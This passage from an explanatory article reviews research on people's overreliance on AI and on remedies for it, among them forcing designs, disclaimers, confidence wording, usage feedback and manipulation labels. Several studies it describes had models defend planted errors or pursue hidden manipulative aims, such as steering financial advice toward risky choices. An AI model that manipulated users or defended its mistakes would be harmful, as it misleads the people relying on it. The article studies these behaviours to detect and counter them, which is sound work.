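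The researchers found direct evidence of some false alarms. They grouped the conversations in which users seemed to treat the AI as an authority, and in the second most common type, users instead took the position of authority and made the AI call them "Master".

The usual way to check a classifier is to have people read a random sample of the conversations it flagged and count how many are real failures. They also need to read some unflagged ones to estimate how many it missed. Privacy makes this difficult. Nobody read the 1.5 million conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar ones. The 50 that a person rated came from users who had shared them with Anthropic by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. The published rates are therefore good evidence that these conversations occur, but only a rough estimate of how often.

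### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, shortly before that. But the rise took several months, so the release can't fully explain it. Personal topics also became more common, but the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems with an AI, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations.

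Better models could even have raised the potentially harmful share of rated conversations without any additional harm. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are potentially harmful and 400 are complaints about simple failures, such as broken code. If a better model halves those complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the potentially harmful share rises from 5% to 6.25%. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Giving a new model to a random half of users would at least show how much of a change was due to the model.

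### Why approval ratings are a poor alarm

The researchers found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Companies therefore can't rely on the ratings they already collect to find these conversations.

Approval fell below average only when there were signs that people had made judgments or taken actions that weren't their own. The drop partly reflects how those signs were defined, since regret was one of them. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A company watching its ratings would therefore miss the users who were most thoroughly misled, and would learn about the others only after they had acted.

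Many of these conversations may have been helpful, so high approval doesn't prove that people enjoy being harmed. In a related test, the researchers had a model grade replies on whether they took over the user's judgment. In one pair, both replies advised a parent to hold firm during a toddler's tantrum. The model flagged the more commanding reply but not the one that added that the parent knew the child best. A parent dealing with a tantrum might reasonably prefer the more commanding reply.

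In that test, the researchers also examined a preference model, a program developers use in training to score replies by predicting how much people will like them. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations and picked the ones that the preference model scored highest. This barely changed how often the replies took over the user's judgment. Training on such scores may therefore do little to fix the problem or make it worse.

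### Behaviour that went with missed errors

People's behavior while using a model may reveal more than their ratings of it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people using GPT-4. The participants ranked items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized an article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the model's answers and told it to defend them.

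For the summary and trip tasks, overreliance was the share of planted errors that ended up in a person's work. For the ranking task, it was how much worse people did with the model than without it. Five patterns of behaviour correlated with high or low overreliance.

| Behaviour | Task | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute without editing | Pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text |
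| Reading the task | Summary, trip | No clear pattern | Read the task page carefully at the start |
| Consulting the model | Ranking | Went back to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Changed specific words and sentences |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused, questioned the answer, then accepted it | No clear pattern |

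These behaviours are weak indicators of overreliance so far. The analysis found 154 groups of similar behaviour, of which 54 held up in separate test data, and only 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low overreliance. Some patterns are based on very few people, and the one for hesitating is based on nine. The researchers say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. People may also paste quickly because they are short of time or uninterested in the task.

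Hesitation in a transcript can look like healthy checking even when the person is overrelying on the model. Questions like one person's "But there is no air on the moon?" went with more overreliance, because people put them to the model that had made the mistake and then believed its defence. An ordinary model might have admitted the error, so the pattern could be weaker in everyday use. Evaluators should still distinguish between asking the model again and checking somewhere else.

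Most of the other patterns don't appear in chat logs, since people read the task and edit their text outside the chat. The same problem affects Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, which looked for signs of checking in nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, according to The Decoder. When Claude had produced a finished product, such as a document or a program, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the chat. They may have been less careful, or checked the product by running or reading it. As PYMNTS's *Classrooms Turn AI Into a Lesson in Collaboration* notes, the index can't detect checks made outside the chat.

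### Students who want answers

Chat logs are better at showing what people ask for. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI systems. They measured six things:

- how much real back-and-forth there was
- whether students explored ideas or sought answers
- how often they resisted hints
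- whether they were working through an assignment
- how their behaviour changed before exams
- how far use was concentrated in a few weeks

Language models scored the first four, and the researchers rated 248 conversations themselves to check the scores. Scoring each message separately worked better than scoring a whole conversation at once. For exploring versus answer-seeking, message-by-message scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings, compared with 0.47 for whole-conversation scores.

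Four hundred of the conversations were with optional tutors, most of which guided students with questions and hints. The other 100 came from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted assistant for all their work.

| | Optional tutors | Unrestricted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly seeking answers | 66.5% | 92.0% |
| Mainly exploring | 15.5% | 2.0% |
| Engagement score, from 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

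Engagement was about the same in both groups, so a university that tracked only engagement would have missed the difference. Tracking satisfaction would not have helped either, because in a separate set of 100 student conversations, satisfaction ratings had no correlation (−0.02) with whether students were exploring or seeking answers.

Kobler and colleagues conclude that the way a course uses AI matters more than the system's design or what students prefer. Their data can't establish this, because the data on the unrestricted assistant came from a single course with its own subject and students. They also didn't test what anyone learned. In the withdrawal tests, people who used a model mainly to get answers did worse without it. Answer-seeking is therefore a reasonable warning sign of de-skilling or never-skilling, but it doesn't measure either.

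The study's automated method also raised many false alarms on a tool that gave medical students practice with past exam questions. It flagged 72% of the tool's conversations as assignment-related, while the human raters identified only 7%. Even if the method caught every real case, about nine in ten of its flags were wrong. It had apparently flagged legitimate practice as students getting their homework done for them.

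### Counting reported incidents

Another source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models read the title and description of each of its 1,339 entries. They counted an entry as a case of overreliance only if all three models agreed, which gave 147 cases, or 11%. The number of cases per year has grown as people have used AI more.

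One of the researchers then labelled 100 of the entries by hand without seeing the models' labels. The researcher judged that about 70% of the entries the models had counted were overreliance, which suggests about 103 real cases among the 147. But the researcher also found overreliance in about 17% of the entries the models had not counted. At that rate, the other 1,192 entries would contain about 200 more cases, so the true count could be about 300, twice the models' count. This is only a rough estimate, because the published results don't match the description of the sample. Half of the 100 entries should have been ones the models had counted, but the share in the results table is 37%.

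Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't show how often people overrely on AI, because we would also need to know how many times they used it, including when nothing went wrong. The count also depends on somebody noticing the harm and reporting it. Lawyers who cite invented cases in court are likely to end up in the database, but a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may never learn that it was wrong. Measuring overreliance as a share of all incidents doesn't solve the problem, because that share would fall if reports of deepfake scams doubled while overreliance stayed the same. The database is most useful as a source of examples that evaluators can turn into tests.

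### Which failures logs can reveal

| Failure | What a log can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Wrong output that the user says they will act on, and decisions they hand over | What they would have decided alone, and checks or edits outside the chat |
| Miscalibrated trust | Remarks such as "you know better than me" | How often they expect the model to be right |
| Metacognitive blindness | Who contributed what to the conversation | What users believe about their own performance and ability |
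| Bias transfer | The model's lean, and users repeating it | Whether they already leaned that way, and how they judge later cases alone |
| Manipulation | Pressure, false claims and unequal treatment of options | The model's hidden instructions, and whether the influence worked |
| De-skilling | Users handing over more of the work as time passes | What they can still do without the model |

Logs are therefore most informative about overreliance and attempts at manipulation, because part of the evidence is in the text. They are least informative about metacognitive blindness and de-skilling, since measuring these requires asking people about themselves or testing them without the AI. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't have seen whether anyone handed more work to the AI from month to month.

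Linking logs to other records provides some of the missing information. The hypothetical hospital could match each conversation to the diagnosis the doctor entered and to the patient's later test results. It would then know when the model was wrong and whether the doctor accepted the error, but not whether she would have made the same mistake without the model.

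## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Suppose the linked records confirm that the hospital's doctors accept too many of the model's mistakes. The hospital adds a warning to every answer, urging doctors to think again before they agree, and repeats the test from the invented study. The doctors' first diagnoses and the model's answers are the same as before.

| Invented study | Without the warning | With the warning |
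|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model both right from the start | 50 | 50 |
| Doctor accepted a useful correction | 24 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Doctor kept a right diagnosis when the model was wrong | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Right diagnoses in total | 78 | 75 |

The warning raises relative self-reliance from 0.40 to 0.70 but lowers relative AI reliance from 0.80 to 0.60. It prevents three wrong diagnoses and causes six, so three more patients end up with a wrong diagnosis. The warning would still look like a success if the hospital checked only whether doctors resist the model's errors.

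At these rates, the warning raises the score only if the model is right in fewer than 60% of the cases where it contradicts the doctor, and here it is right in 75%. Experimenters often make half of the advice wrong to collect enough errors. If the model had been wrong in half of the 40 disagreements here, the warning would have raised the score by two. A hospital that reads about a successful remedy should therefore redo the calculation with its own model's error rate.

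### Making people answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people stop and think before they can go on. Medicine and aviation used such designs, including checklists, long before chatbots existed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested them as a remedy for overreliance on AI.

The analysis covered 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some designs immediately showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation. The forcing designs made people think first, for instance by having them decide for themselves or wait for the suggestion.

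| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance and undid a little under half of the harm from wrong suggestions, but it barely changed accuracy across all the questions. A 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, so people probably did somewhat worse where the AI was right. None of the forcing designs clearly beat the others, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works best.

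*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared American doctors who worked out each case before consulting a customized GPT-4 with others who could use it from the start, 70 doctors in all. Those who answered first scored 75% on a test of diagnostic reasoning before they saw the model's view and 82% afterwards. Those who had the model from the start scored 85%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who had the model from the start scored about nine points higher than those who answered first.

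The trial provides little evidence about protection against errors, because the model alone scored at least 87% and the doctors had few serious mistakes to catch. When the doctors went first, the model also received their answers, and the transcripts suggest that its analysis wasn't always independent of them.

Having the doctor answer first does give the hospital the record it needs to calculate both reliance measures. It might also preserve the doctor's skill, because the doctor still diagnoses every case, but neither experiment tested this.

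### Disclaimers, highlights and hints

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other remedies. Their 400 participants answered law school reasoning questions and guessed how many beans were in a jar. Everyone answered first, then saw advice written by GPT-4o. Some people saw a sentence reminding them to verify the advice, some saw red or pink highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was higher, and others saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it.

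The table shows results for the law school questions, where half of the advice was wrong. The last column applies the same changes in reliance to the invented doctors.

| Advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Invented doctors' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.66 | 0.44 | 78.0 |
| With a disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 80.7 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 75.6 |
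| With the answer left implicit | 0.58 | 0.63 | 77.5 |

Highlighting made people much better at resisting wrong advice, but it could leave doctors who use a good model worse off. The last column is only an illustration, because the changes in relative AI reliance could all be due to chance. The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and it didn't do so on the jar task. Leaving the answer implicit also slowed people down. On the jar task, they spent nearly twice as long on such advice, relative to the time they had taken to answer alone.

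A disclaimer had no detectable effect on how often medical students followed advice attributed to ChatGPT. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 students three ambiguous cases. After making each first diagnosis, the students read advice that argued for the other one. They switched 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without it. Since they rarely followed the advice even without a warning, there was little reliance to reduce. We also can't tell from this trial whether switching was a mistake, because the cases fitted both diagnoses.

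Patients may not see such warnings anyway. O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that companies have dropped their medical disclaimers.

Training users is another common proposal. In the trial of 44 physicians, the group that received planted errors reasoned less accurately. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial can't show whether training helps, because both groups had completed the same AI literacy programme. Testing that would require training a random half of the doctors and giving all of them planted errors.

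Users' opinions of a remedy are a poor guide to whether it works. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it, did worse on the questions it got wrong. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One prompt was to spot the assumptions behind the plan, and another was to consider what would happen if a key step changed. People rated the what-if prompt as more helpful, but those who used it accepted flawed drafts more often than those who used the assumptions prompt.

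The assumptions prompt is still unproven as a remedy, because neither prompt changed overreliance significantly compared with no prompt. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was the least accurate. Evidence on writing is also scarce. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most remedies are for decisions with a right answer, whereas people who write with a model want to keep working without interruption.

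### Wording and sources

A doctor can't tell which answers to check if they all carry the same warning, but wording that varies with the model's certainty might help. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

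Wording that influences people this much helps only if it matches how likely the answer is to be right. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, matching it to the model's internal probabilities improved people's calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model in the invented study hedged on 20 cases, including 12 of its 20 errors. Doctors who rechecked those cases would find 12 errors, twice as many as when they followed their own doubts. If the model hedged on every answer, its hedges would give doctors no more information than the blanket warning.

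Sources give people something to check, but a link can also make an answer look reliable to someone who never opens it. An evaluator should vary sources separately from explanations, because explanations alone can raise reliance. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes and extends an experiment of this kind that Kim and colleagues designed in 2025. People answered eight difficult questions with help from a model. The researchers varied whether the model's response was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it had clickable sources.

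The later study also attached inconsistent explanations to some right answers, which is useful because a visible contradiction might make people distrust right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Feedback on one's own use of the model

None of these remedies addresses the loss of practice. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier and colleagues) reports a preregistered experiment on two that might. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised fraction problems and then solved six more without help. Those who practised with an AI assistant knew from the start that they would lose it for the test. The assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only to people who asked for it.

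One group practised without AI. The other four had the assistant and received feedback, a points reward, both or neither. This 2×2 design let the researchers estimate the effects of feedback and reward separately.

The feedback appeared after each practice problem. A language model summarized how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on the next problem. It did not tell them how much help to ask for. The reward for a right answer was ten points if the person had asked for no help or only for guidance, five if they had asked for a partial result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

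| Group | People | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51). The effects look smaller in percentage points, with requests for complete answers falling by about five and test scores rising by about five. The reward had no significant effect on either.

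The evidence that feedback improved test scores is weak. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test performance, so neither effect would have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test. A simpler comparison of people's averages gives stronger evidence for the fall in requests than for the rise in scores.

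There was also little harm for the feedback to prevent. People who had the assistant without the feedback did not do significantly worse in the test than people who had practised without AI. Fewer than 40% of them ever asked for a complete answer, perhaps because they had to ask explicitly. The feedback might matter more with an ordinary chatbot, which often gives the whole solution unprompted, but the experiment didn't test one.

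Feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for complete answers. People were about equally likely to ask for at least one complete answer with or without feedback. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked again on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The reward made people use the assistant less but didn't improve how they used it. When people in the reward group did ask for help, they asked for the complete answer on 63% of problems, compared with 51% in the feedback group.

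Maier and colleagues call this metacognitive feedback, but it did not measurably improve how well people judged their own performance. Before the test, people predicted how many of the six problems they would solve. Every group underestimated its score by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 problems, and the groups did not differ significantly. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in each group, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.76. This second comparison is weak because it excludes 303 people who solved all six problems or none, and so had no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare.

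Feedback is therefore a promising remedy for never-skilling, at least over a single session. A hospital whose doctors misjudge their own ability would need a different remedy.

### Study modes

ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode offer students a related remedy by favouring guiding questions over finished answers. Much of the evidence for this approach comes from tutors that researchers set up themselves. The tutor version in Bastani and colleagues' experiment prevented the loss in exam scores but did not raise them above the control group's. *Designing Against Deskilling* also cites a trial in which a tutor that followed good teaching practice outperformed active learning in class.

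Those results may not carry over to the commercial products, because students have to choose a study mode and can leave it whenever they want an answer. The same paper cites evidence that students bypass such restrictions when they have access to an unrestricted assistant, and that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system.

A school could test a study mode by assigning it to a random half of its students and giving everyone an exam without AI some weeks later. It should analyze students who abandon the study mode as part of their original group, because leaving them out would show only how well it works for students who like it. The school should also report the weaker students' results separately, since an average could hide harm to them.

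### Pointing out manipulative tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that labels manipulation during the conversation. 488 Americans asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. After the AI's third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they saw tags on suspect replies and could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the motive behind it.

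These labels prevented most of the movement toward the AI's aim, but DISARM took them from the AI's own plan, which a real manipulator would not share, instead of detecting the manipulation itself. The researchers had first tried using a language model to find the tactics in the text, but the model agreed with human annotators little more often than chance would predict, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. DISARM is therefore strong evidence that accurate labels help, but nobody yet knows how to produce them for an uncooperative AI.

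The experiment also had no honest AI for comparison, so it can't show whether labels would lead people to reject good advice. In the invented study of the sponsored blood test, disclosing the sponsor prevented necessary tests as well as unnecessary ones. The hospital could test labels with four groups of doctors, each using either an honest or a sponsored model, with labels on or off. The group with the honest model and labels would show how much harm false alarms do.

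The labels changed people's view of the AI more than their willingness to act on its advice. Trust in the AI's good intentions was 3.5 on a seven-point scale among people who saw labels, compared with 5.0 among those who didn't. Even with labels, about 40% of people's messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. Counting how often users object would therefore have missed much of the protection the labels gave.

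### Which failures have a tested remedy

| Failure | What experiments have shown | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Forcing, disclaimers and highlighting can reduce it, at least on some tasks | Useful corrections rejected, total score and time |
| Miscalibrated trust | Wording matched to the model's confidence helps | Whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as their average trust |
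| Metacognitive blindness | Feedback on use did not measurably help | Self-estimates with the model and without it |
| Bias transfer | Warnings about opinionated assistants failed | Direction of errors on new cases without the model |
| Manipulation | Accurate labels and detailed notices reduce it | Good advice rejected |
| De-skilling | Hints and feedback look promising for learners | Results weeks later, and for weaker users |

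Remedies for bias transfer and metacognitive blindness are still mostly proposals. Since warnings did not protect writers from an opinionated assistant, correcting the model's bias is probably a better first step than asking users to resist it. Where nobody can correct the bias, the hospital could have a second doctor diagnose important cases without the model. For metacognitive blindness, the hospital could give a random half of its doctors a monthly report of their scores with and without the model, then check whether they become better than the other half at estimating their own scores.

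There is also little evidence on how to protect people who already have a skill. Hints and feedback were tested on people practising fractions or school mathematics, but an experienced doctor may instead need regular practice on whole cases. The hospital could have a random half of its doctors diagnose one day's cases each week without the model, then give both groups a withdrawal test after six months. It would also have to count any extra mistakes made on those days, because they could harm patients.
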